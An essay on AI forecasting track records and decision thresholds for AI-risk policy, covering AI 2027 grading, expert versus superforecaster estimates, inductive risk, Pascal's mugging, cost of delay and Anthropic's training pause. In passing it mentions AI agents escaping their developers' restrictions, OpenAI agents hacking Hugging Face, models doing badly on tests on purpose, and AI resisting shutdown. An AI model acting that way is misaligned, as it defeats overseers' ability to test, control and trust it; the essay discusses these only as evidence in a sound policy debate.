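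*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it makes many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how fast each quantity had moved with its pace in the scenario. In February they put overall progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, newer data had raised the figure to about 75%.

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The scenario appeared in April 2025, so its takeoff begins about 21 months later and ends after about 33. At 65% of that pace, those periods become about 32 and 51 months, and the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from the summer of 2027 to the end of 2028. A pace of 65% to 75% is an impressive result for a scenario that many readers dismissed as science fiction, though it concerns the early and least dramatic part of the story.

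Accuracy varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but they reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, and in September 2026 Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year, compared with the $38 billion predicted for the leading company. The group's original graph of time horizons contained an error, so progress was either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on which curve counts as the prediction. Forecasters who grade their own work have to make many such choices. Lifland and Kokotajlo published theirs in a spreadsheet, so critics can redo the grading with different choices.

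The group's later AI Futures Model failed in the opposite direction. Even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance to the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic. On this measure, progress is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in the model but could not firmly conclude where it lay.

One surprise of this size should greatly reduce confidence in a model. Suppose someone was 80% sure that the model was sound, and thought a speed-up this large had a 4% chance if it was and a 30% chance if it wasn't. The probability of a sound model and such a speed-up was then 0.8 × 0.04, or 3.2%, and the probability of a faulty model and such a speed-up was 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. After the speed-up, confidence in the model should drop from 80% to 3.2/9.2, or about 35%.

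However, the 1.7 is an estimate. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be a factor of only about 1.2, and the model might have been close. Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier partly because of this estimate, which a later assessment could revise.

The bold forecasters predicted somewhat too much progress for 2025 and, apparently, too little for late 2026. They have still come closer than the typical expert, and because they have erred in both directions, they are less likely to be simply enthusiasts who got lucky. Their record is too short to show whether the superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 or 2029.

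### Whether errors about speed bear on loss of dominance

People worried about AI often treat these results as support for their view, because superforecasters gave low estimates of both AI progress and AI risk, and they underestimated progress. The tournament allows a rough check on how much that error affects their risk estimates. Hadshar reports that in a follow-up survey, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 assuming AGI arrives by 2070.

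| Median answer among those who took the survey | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters' risk estimate depends a good deal on when they expect AGI. If they became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, their own answers imply that they should more than quadruple that estimate. The experts' estimate would rise too, and would still be six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. Most of the disagreement is about what happens once AGI exists, which no benchmark result has tested.

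The comparison isn't exact. The follow-up question didn't specify that AI had to cause the extinction, so some of the rise may reflect other dangers. AGI in 2030 could also be more dangerous than AGI in 2069, because people would have less time to prepare, and the survey didn't separate the two.

A second study asked about an outcome very close to loss of dominance. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and discussion. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it. At the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, down from 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, up from 0.10%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

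The sceptics and the worried group largely agree that powerful AI is coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The question doesn't require a bad outcome, and one reader wondered whether it would cover people who willingly follow the advice of loyal AI systems. The sceptics were picturing centuries in which people remain in charge even though AI outperforms them at almost everything. A forecaster who is wrong about the year AGI arrives may still be right about how long people remain in charge afterwards.

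Errors about speed could matter more than this suggests, because the sceptics used the same assumption, that the world usually changes slowly, to judge both how soon AI would advance and how likely a sudden catastrophe was. If a rule of thumb fails repeatedly on one kind of AI question, it deserves less trust on others. The worried group started from the idea that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones, and the recent benchmarks don't weaken that comparison.

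However, the assumption of slow change has failed only for what AI can do. So far it has held for jobs and economic growth. For humans to lose dominance, AI would have to become very capable, and control over decisions would have to shift. That shift seems at least as similar to a change in society as to a rise in test scores, so a sceptic can fairly say that the slow part of the record is the relevant one. Others can reply that AI systems that seize control would not wait for society to adopt them. That reply assumes the systems would seek control and be able to take it, which depends on Carlsmith's later premises rather than on the forecasting record.

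It seems right to let the record of 2022 to 2026 change beliefs about when AGI will arrive a lot, and beliefs about whether it will dominate humans only a little. Sceptics whose low risk estimates rested mainly on AGI being far away have to raise them. Those who expected AGI to arrive but stay under control have lost only some of their confidence in a rule of thumb. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks the risk is high and foresaw the mathematics results has shown an understanding of how training improves AI, but none of their predictions about takeover has been tested yet.

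### Questions due by 2030

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, and they will be more useful for judging forecasts of when AGI will arrive than forecasts of AI risk. In one, the philosopher Nick Bostrom will judge whether AGI exists by then. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. Someone who had trusted both groups equally should favour the experts by 9 to 1 if Bostrom says yes, but the superforecasters by only about 52 to 48 if he says no. Other questions cover labour force participation in rich countries and software's share of the American economy. The answers would show whether society is still changing slowly after several more years of rapid progress in AI.

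The institute will also learn whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on extinction from those who forecast badly. A clear relationship over that period would be much more informative than the lack of one over two or three years, although 2030 is still 70 years before 2100.

On risk itself, participants in the 2023 study looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would bring the two sides closer. Near-term economic effects and most measures of AI capability were poor candidates, even though they take up most of the public argument. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from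 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

That is a small effect for one of the best questions anyone could find. The institute gives the example of a sceptic who starts at 1% and a worrying event that has a 20% chance of happening. The sceptic would move to 3.4% if it happened and to 0.4% if it didn't, and would remain far below the worried group either way. Several such questions together could do more, but nobody knows how much, because their answers are probably correlated.

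The two sides would also be moved by different evidence: the sceptics most by AI that harmfully seeks power in the real world or by new lethal technologies, and the worried group by progress in alignment research. A tournament meant to inform the argument about dominance would need questions of both kinds. Its questions could cover how often AI agents resist being switched off, whether methods that make today's models safe still work on the next generation, and how many important decisions companies and governments let AI make without a person's approval. The hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in the summer of 2026 is closer to the evidence the sceptics asked for than any score on FrontierMath. Forecasters could start predicting how many such incidents there will be next year and how serious they will get, which would give them a record on the subject that divides them.

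## Should higher stakes lower the standard of evidence?

Forecasters will need years to build a track record on incidents in which AI escapes human control, but governments and companies have to make decisions about AI before then. Some people argue that weaker evidence should be enough when everyone's life is at stake. They often confuse the claim that high stakes should make us think a danger is more likely with the claim that high stakes should change how sure we need to be before we act.

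Higher stakes lower the standard of evidence for acting on a forecast, but not for believing it. A more valuable house is no more likely to catch fire, but its owner has more reason to insure it. High stakes are also a good reason to check the evidence more carefully, which may raise or lower the estimated probability.

People who confuse the two claims can count the stakes twice. Suppose a forecaster believes a risk is 2% but reports 10% to be safe. An official who then adds a safety margin to the 10% will take more precautions than either of them would have chosen based on 2%. A forecaster who rounds 2% down to zero to avoid sounding alarmist misleads the official just as badly.

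### Inductive risk

Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this risk forces scientists to make moral judgements. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer should be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

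Let p be the probability that a batch is good, A the harm from selling a bad batch, and B the harm from discarding a good one. Selling is the better choice if pB is greater than (1 − p)A, or equivalently if p is greater than A / (A + B). The manufacturer therefore needs to be 80% sure that a batch is good if selling bad buckles is four times as harmful as discarding good ones, and 99.99% sure if selling a toxic batch of the drug is 9,999 times as harmful as discarding a safe one.

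Rudner wondered how sure the physicists of the Manhattan Project had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recounts that three of them studied whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They thought this very unlikely, but their report ended by calling further work "highly desirable", and the project tested the bomb anyway. Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The report judged that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources, and it called for further research, but OpenAI released the model.

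The main objection to Rudner came from Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. A scientist who tests a batch of polio vaccine may not know whether a doctor will give it to children or a vet will give it to monkeys. The doctor needs to be surer than the vet, so no single decision to accept the vaccine as safe can suit both. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should give both of them the probability that it is safe and let each weigh the consequences. Rudner had already argued that anyone who states a probability has accepted the hypothesis that it is the right one. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept that hypothesis either, but admitted that science doesn't usually look like this, since physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without saying how probable they are.

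Douglas (2000) gives a better reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, arguing that moral choices enter much earlier, while scientists are still producing the evidence. A toxicologist who tests whether dioxin causes cancer in animals has to choose a level of statistical significance. A stricter level gives fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, reduces both kinds of error. Officials who receive the result may never hear about this choice, so they can't correct for it.

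People who test AI systems make similar choices. When they check whether a model can help build a biological weapon, they have to decide how long to keep trying before concluding that it can't, and stopping early makes them more likely to miss a real danger. Häggström adds that no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet after release. A model might also do badly on purpose, so testers have to rely on the model being honest, which is partly what the test is meant to check.

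Jeffrey's advice still suits forecasts of AI risk because the people who use them face different decisions. A mathematician choosing a research topic can act on much weaker evidence than a government considering a ban. Douglas gives forecasters a good reason to publish the choices they made in reaching an estimate, but no reason to adjust the final estimate to fit the stakes.

### The action threshold

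Once officials have a probability, they need three more numbers to decide whether a measure is worthwhile. Let p be the risk of catastrophe without the measure, r the share of that risk the measure would remove, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the cost of the measure. The expected loss is pL without the measure and p(1 − r)L + C with it. The measure is worthwhile if it makes the total smaller, which simplifies to:

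p × r × L > C

Dividing by r × L gives the lowest risk at which to act, C / (r × L).

Suppose the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people and we value each life at $1 million, so the loss L is $8 quadrillion. A measure that removes 10% of the risk and costs $1 trillion is then worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe, p, is above 0.125%. If the measure costs $30 trillion, roughly a quarter of the world's annual output, p has to be above 3.75%.

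| Cost of the measure | Threshold if it removes 10% of the risk | If it removes 1% | If it removes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.00125% | 0.0125% | 0.125% |
| $1 trillion | 0.125% | 1.25% | 12.5% |
| $30 trillion | 3.75% | 37.5% | Never worthwhile |

A million dollars per life is low. American regulators use more than $10 million, which would cut every threshold by a factor of more than ten, and counting future generations would cut them further. But if humanity lost its dominance and people still lived comfortably, many would put the loss far below $8 quadrillion. Unlike the regret tables some planners use, this rule requires a probability, though often only a rough one.

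### Which disagreements change the decision

In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast of extinction from AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. Both forecasts are above 0.125%, so both groups should support the $1 trillion measure that removes 10% of the risk. Both are also below 3.75%, so both groups should reject the $30 trillion version. They would disagree only about versions costing between about $3 trillion and $24 trillion.

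The worried people and sceptics in the 2023 study were much further apart. The sceptics, with a probability of 0.12%, would narrowly reject the $1 trillion measure, while the worried group, with 20%, would pay up to $160 trillion for it. Their disagreement about probability therefore affects almost every expensive policy they might consider.

Disagreements about r matter as much as disagreements about p, because the formula multiplies the two. Someone who thinks a policy would remove 1% of the risk instead of 10% would have to believe the risk is ten times as high to support the policy.

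A measure that increases the risk has a negative r, so it fails at any p. Suppose one country halts AI development, a less careful developer elsewhere takes the lead, and the risk rises by a twentieth. The expected harm from the halt is then $4 trillion if p is 1% and $40 trillion if p is 10%, not counting the cost of the halt itself. People who think the risk is high therefore have the strongest reason to check that a policy would work. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, a higher estimate of the risk strengthens their case against restriction.

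Usually nobody is sure whether r, the share of the risk that a measure removes, is positive. If a measure has a 60% chance of removing a tenth of the risk and a 40% chance of adding a tenth, it removes 2% of the risk on average. The threshold for a $1 trillion measure then rises from 0.125% to 0.625%.

### The case for caution at 1%

Häggström asks readers to imagine a taxi ride with two close family members. A drawbridge ahead is starting to open, and the driver offers to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. Nobody knew the probability of disaster in Altman's case, eight billion lives were at stake instead of four, and Altman had asked hardly any of those people for permission. Häggström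 thinks each of these differences gave Altman a stronger duty to hold back than the driver had.

The number of lives at risk and the lack of permission seem to favor restraint, though Häggström accepts that GPT-5 could do far more good than saving five minutes in a taxi. The unknown probability is a weaker reason for restraint, because it could also be far below 1%, and the average over its possible values is what matters.

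The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI. Aaronson's own is 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns companies against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. The risks may not be independent, since one flaw in the usual training methods could make many models dangerous at once. The total risk would then be lower, but such a limit would still make sense only for AI development as a whole.

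The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes a more modest argument in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026). He claims that humanity will eventually build superintelligence, that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of this happening within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long. Since we shouldn't neglect a credible near-term risk of this kind, he concludes that AI risk calls for urgent research and precautions, though he leaves open which ones.

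The 1% in this argument is the chance that the technology arrives, not the chance of a catastrophe. If its arrival had a 10% chance of causing extinction, p would be 0.1%, and a measure that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth up to $800 billion. That would pay for a lot of research but wouldn't justify a $30 trillion halt. Chappell wanted to show only that nobody should dismiss the subject, and the argument does show that. Using it to defend a halt would require a higher probability of extinction or a more effective measure.

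One reader replied that current AI has no bearing on superintelligence, and that exciting early progress proves little. In 1843 Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do, and a century passed before anyone built a general-purpose digital computer. Chappell answered that a 99% chance of hitting an obstacle still leaves a 1% chance of rapid progress. The reader also argued that researchers can't usefully study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist. This objection is stronger, because if r is close to zero, the research isn't worthwhile at any plausible probability. But it has weakened since January, because AI agents have escaped their developers' restrictions and researchers can now test methods of control on similar systems.

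### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor warn in AI as Normal Technology that some arguments about extinction work the same way. If extinction is unfathomably bad because it prevents all future lives, avoiding it should always be everyone's top priority, however unlikely it is. In the formula above, the threshold falls towards zero as L grows, so almost any measure that might help would pass.

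Pascal's mugging is a version of the problem without infinities. A stranger demands your wallet and promises to save a thousand lives by magic in return. You put the chance that this is true at one in a trillion, so the stranger raises the offer to a quadrillion lives. The expected number of lives saved is now a thousand, and by a strict expected-value calculation, you should hand over the wallet. Almost everyone thinks this is wrong, but philosophers disagree about what the mistake is.

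Häggström considers a case in which releasing GPT-5 has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He would give that number great weight but wouldn't call the release immoral on that basis alone. Counting the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in the future raises the expected deaths to 10 billion. Häggström now considers including future people an impractical detour, because the people alive today are reason enough to act.

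In Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), Thorstad objects to "even a 1% chance" arguments. In Thorstad's view, people who lack evidence for an implausible claim often give it a modest-sounding probability and rely on the high stakes to make it matter. Anyone can make the same argument for an invented threat. Pascal's critics can imagine a god who punishes believers, and Thorstad imagines a future dictator named Carol who tortures every living being. Most such stories are incompatible with one another, so nearly all of them must have tiny probabilities, and anyone who claims 1% for one of them needs to argue for it. Combining such claims lowers the probability further, since an argument that needs three independent claims, each with a 1% chance of being true, has a one-in-a-million chance of being sound.

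Chappell replied that reasonable people disagree about what is implausible to begin with, and that Thorstad can't treat one set of starting beliefs as the default. *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (Chappell, 2025) had already drawn on Ord and colleagues' point that a very low probability estimate may be much smaller than the chance of an error in the reasoning behind it.

Thorstad's objection is strong against arguments that depend on astronomical numbers of future people, but much weaker against the thresholds above, which count only people alive today. The tournament's figures of 0.38% and 3% may be badly wrong, but they are far above one in a trillion. People take precautions against risks far smaller than these. Thorstad quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who point out that cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and that nobody calls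 it fanatical to wear a helmet.

The relevant number is p × r, the chance that the measure itself prevents a catastrophe. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening (p) and the measure has a 10% chance of preventing it (r), that number is one in a thousand, which is well within the range of ordinary public policy. A single donor might have only a one-in-a-billion chance of making the difference, which is closer to the tiny probabilities in Pascalian arguments. But Thorstad accepts that the odds look better if we assess many people's efforts together.

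It can be reasonable to pursue an unlikely result if it is valuable enough. Jeffrey found this reasoning in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates defends inquiry even though it may fail. If knowledge is worth a thousand times the effort, looking for it makes sense even when the chance of success is only one in a thousand.

For AI, the rival stories worth taking seriously are those in which caution leads to disaster. A halt might let a reckless developer take the lead, or leave humanity without AI's help against a pandemic. These stories are far more credible than the one about a dictator named Carol, so the estimate of r should include them, and they could make it negative.

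### The burden of proof

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on people who want to restrict AI, since these people use high estimates of the risk to justify limiting others' freedom. On their view, advocates of restriction must defend their estimates against the suspicion that they are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equal need to ask whether the estimates are too low, unless somebody uses low estimates to justify restrictions. Häggström places the burden on AI developers, who he thinks should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a system.

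Neither side can currently prove its case, so the policy largely depends on who bears the burden of proof. Development continues if the burden falls on those who want restrictions, and has to stop if it falls on the developers.

Existing law uses both approaches. In many countries a government has to justify restricting speech, whereas a drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. Powerful AI seems closer to medicine, because its users can't easily judge the danger. It also endangers people who never chose to use it. Häggström considers whether developers should need everyone's informed consent, as doctors need a patient's, but giving each person a veto would stop almost every large engineering project. He suggests democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. That standard is appealing, but voters in one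 country can't consent for everyone else.

It seems better for the burden of proof to grow with the cost of a decision. A rule that companies must report serious incidents costs little, so weak evidence can justify it. A ban on releasing models openly costs more and needs more evidence. Similarly, a company that releases a slightly better chatbot should have less to prove than one that puts AI in charge of its research. The formula already requires a higher p when C is higher, but it ignores who bears that cost. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an official should be able to explain a policy to the people who bear its costs, and this holds even when the calculation favours acting.

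### Preparing too little and preparing too much

Sarma and colleagues describe the harm from preparing too late and from preparing too early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies may deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards while regulators improvise. If it arrives in 2050, governments that prepared early will have spent money sooner than necessary, but they will have trained staff and better ways to test AI. This makes early preparation look like the safer choice.

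Too much precaution also does harm. Large companies can afford to comply with complicated rules more easily than start-ups can. Barriers to open models could concentrate power in a few laboratories, and badly written rules could block the use of AI for defence against attacks. Nobody can count the discoveries that researchers never made because a rule discouraged them. Sarma and colleagues note that people easily overlook such diffuse and delayed harms, whereas a failure to prepare would be obvious.

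They also warn that the comparison can justify almost any amount of spending, because each new measure might be the one that prevents a catastrophe. The threshold limits spending because later measures usually achieve less than earlier ones. Suppose p is 1% and a government spends in steps of $100 billion. If the first step removes 5% of the risk, it is worth $4 trillion. If the second removes another 1%, it is worth $800 billion. A third step that removes 0.1% is worth only $80 billion, so the government should stop after two. Officials would have to guess these values of r, but rough guesses are enough to rule out unlimited spending.

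### The cost of delay

When a measure slows AI down, people lose the benefits AI would have brought in the meantime. In June and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which together killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. According to *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects these diseases to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid, a difference of 1.15 million deaths that year.

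Suppose that the number of lives saved each year by rapid AI progress climbs from about zero now to 1.15 million in 2050, and that a one-year delay moves this whole path back by a year. Each year, AI then saves only as many people as it would have saved the year before. These shortfalls add up to 1.15 million deaths by 2050, or 0.014% of 8 billion people. Counting only these three diseases, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.014 percentage points, or about 1 in 7,000. The delay would have to remove 1.4% of the risk if the risk is 1%, or almost 4% of it if the risk is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimate.

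Delay could do much more harm than this, because these diseases cause only about 4% of the world's deaths. The same experts expect American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. They also expect advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with about 2% in the past two decades. If a year's delay led to ten times as many deaths, it would have to lower the risk by 0.14 percentage points to be justified, which is more than a third of the total for someone who puts the risk at 0.38%.

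The figure of 1.15 million may also be too high. Many forecasters doubted that treatments discovered by AI would prevent many of these deaths in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep the toll high. Others thought that AI might reduce poverty. The forecasts also compare futures that may differ in ways other than their AI, so AI might not cause the whole gap. A pause in training new models also wouldn't stop doctors and scientists from using existing ones.

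### Evidence-based AI policy

In 2025 researchers argued over how much evidence governments should require before they regulate AI. The *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if it waits, it may have no protection when the danger arrives.

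Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warned that too high a standard of evidence would lead governments to systematically neglect some risks. Researchers can document familiar, measurable harms more easily than unprecedented ones, and AI companies control much of the information about their own systems. Casper and colleagues also noted that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They wanted regulators to start by making the risks easier to study, for example by requiring companies to report incidents and by protecting whistleblowers.

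*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a *Science* article that Narayanan co-wrote, argues that policy should follow scientific understanding rather than hype, but should also speed up the production of evidence. It recommends testing models before release, more openness from companies about safety, monitoring for harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers. The two papers therefore agree on much of what governments should do first and differ mostly over whether hasty action or delay is the greater danger.

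Waiting for evidence can be better than acting at once. If p is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, immediately adopting the $1 trillion measure that removes 10% of the risk gives an average net benefit of about $3.04 trillion. If a study could reveal the true risk first, the government would act only if it was 1%, and the average net benefit would rise to $3.5 trillion. The study would therefore be worth up to about $460 billion, far more than any study of AI risk has cost.

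But the measure may work less well by the time the study is finished. In this example, a government should wait for excellent evidence only if waiting would reduce the measure's effect by no more than about 11%, from removing 10% of the risk to removing 8.9%. It can lessen this trade-off by taking the cheaper precautions while it collects evidence.

### Anthropic's threshold and training delay

Anthropic recently acted on expected dangers. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes an amended prospectus of 10 November in which the company says it has met this threshold. Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in its safety document for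 Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said, though it was unsure, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner explains that both statements can be true because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

Counting expected progress makes a threshold take effect sooner, which leaves more time to build safeguards but also produces more false alarms. In this case the expectation had some outside support, since METR had estimated five days earlier that Anthropic's pace had already roughly doubled. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a test result. A less cautious company could use the same freedom to decide that it doesn't expect to reach its threshold.

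On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says the delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. He adds that neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred prompted the decision.

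In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers can change the odds of disaster through how they train and test their systems, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. Amodei also takes the harm of delay seriously, having lost a father to a disease that became curable a few years later. In the earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei says that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless.

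Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If the medical benefits were postponed by the same amount, the earlier calculation implies about 8,000 extra deaths from the three diseases by 2050. The delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million. Better security might plausibly achieve that, though nobody can measure such a small change.

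Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes Amodei's essay but thinks it doesn't go nearly far enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, so the slowdown would probably need an international agreement. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

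Neither of them requires waiting for a disaster to prove the danger, but a long pause needs much stronger support than a six-week delay. On the same assumptions as before, a ten-year pause would cause about nine million more deaths from the three diseases by 2050. To be justified, it would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.12 percentage points, or about 4% of the median expert's 3% risk. If the pause caused ten times as many deaths, it would have to remove about 40% of that risk, and someone who put the risk at 0.38% couldn't justify the pause even if it eliminated the risk entirely.

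## Which parts of a roadmap to AGI the evidence supports

A government deciding whether to slow AI down, and for how long, needs some idea of what will happen next. Roadmaps offer one, but every roadmap combines several kinds of claim: how many chips and how much money developers will have, in what order AI will reach milestones, when it will reach them, how fast takeoff will be, how quickly AI will spread through the economy, and what will happen to humanity.

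It helps to grade the parts of a roadmap separately, because good evidence about chips doesn't make the dates more reliable. Among the most commonly cited signals, Sarma and colleagues rated robustness as high for trends in computing power and investment and for the general shift towards earlier forecasts, medium for scaling laws, and low for specific dates and economic forecasts. The grades reflect how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts AGI. The table adds the state of the evidence in December 2026.

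| Part of the roadmap | Grade from Sarma and colleagues | Evidence in December 2026 | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and money | High | Strong for the next year or two | Whether more of both will be enough for AGI |
| Order of milestones | None | Good within AI research, poor across fields | Whether AGI needs a new method first |
| Dates | Low, but high for the shift towards earlier dates | Still weak | Which trend to extend |
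| Speed of takeoff | None | Weak, with one relevant measurement | Whether AI's help with research will keep growing |
| Spread through the economy | Low | Fair for today's AI, weak for AGI | Whether very capable AI could remove the obstacles |
| Outcome for humanity | None | Very weak | Whether people could stay in control |

### Chips and money

The computing power used to train leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold every year since 2010. Data centres take years to plan and build, so analysts can see much of the coming supply in advance. Spending is also easy to observe. In 2025 the largest technology companies were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure. By comparison, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, a knowledge base called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade.

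Spending on this scale shows that the companies expect a great deal from AI, but Sarma and colleagues give reasons not to count it as an independent forecast. The companies that invest most also make many of the boldest predictions, and some may be spending mainly because they fear falling behind a competitor. Revenue is better evidence that AI is useful now. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

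OpenAI's pretraining loss suddenly began falling faster, which makes the medium grade for scaling laws less certain. This counts against the expectation that progress would stall, but also against forecasts that assume the laws will hold.

Many researchers doubt that chips and money are enough to reach AGI. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they have no model of the world, can't sense it, and can't plan. Developers may also run out of high-quality public training text between 2026 and 2032, and nobody knows how well machine-made text can replace it. Sarma and colleagues think the best test will be whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can handle problems unlike any they have seen.

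The strongest version of this doubt is that today's systems can't even invent the better methods that would replace them, because that takes a creative leap. AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September counts against this, at least in mathematics, where a computer can check every step. But METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests of AI useful, and designing such tests is closer to choosing a research direction than solving a mathematical problem is. The doubt is therefore weaker than it was a year ago, but nobody has settled it.

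### The order of milestones

The order of the milestones follows partly from their definitions. AI that beats the best experts at virtually every cognitive task must also beat them at AI research, which includes a lot of coding. The AI Futures Model's sequence, from automated coder to superhuman AI researcher to top-expert-dominating AI, is therefore close to certain if AI gets that far. The time between milestones is uncertain and could be months or decades.

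The order in which AI reaches milestones in different fields can only be learned from observation, and experts have been badly wrong about it. In two separate surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines doing every task better than people was about seven years earlier than the median date for AI solving a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem. AI has now solved one, while people still do most jobs. In 2024, a roadmap that put famous mathematics problems near the end would have looked reasonable.

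AI's abilities are uneven, so it is hard to tell how close it is to AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that beats people in 80% of fields might be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. AGI could be close if those fields need only more training data, but reaching it could take a new invention if they need AI that can learn a new job over several months.

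### Dates

The dates are still the weakest of the numbers that people quote most. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set the *AI 2027* scenario in 2027 because they judged it the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot. If a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving in each of the following eight years, 2027 is the most likely year, but the chance that AGI has arrived reaches 50% only at the end of 2030. Readers who thought the group expected AGI by 2027 were overstating the forecast.

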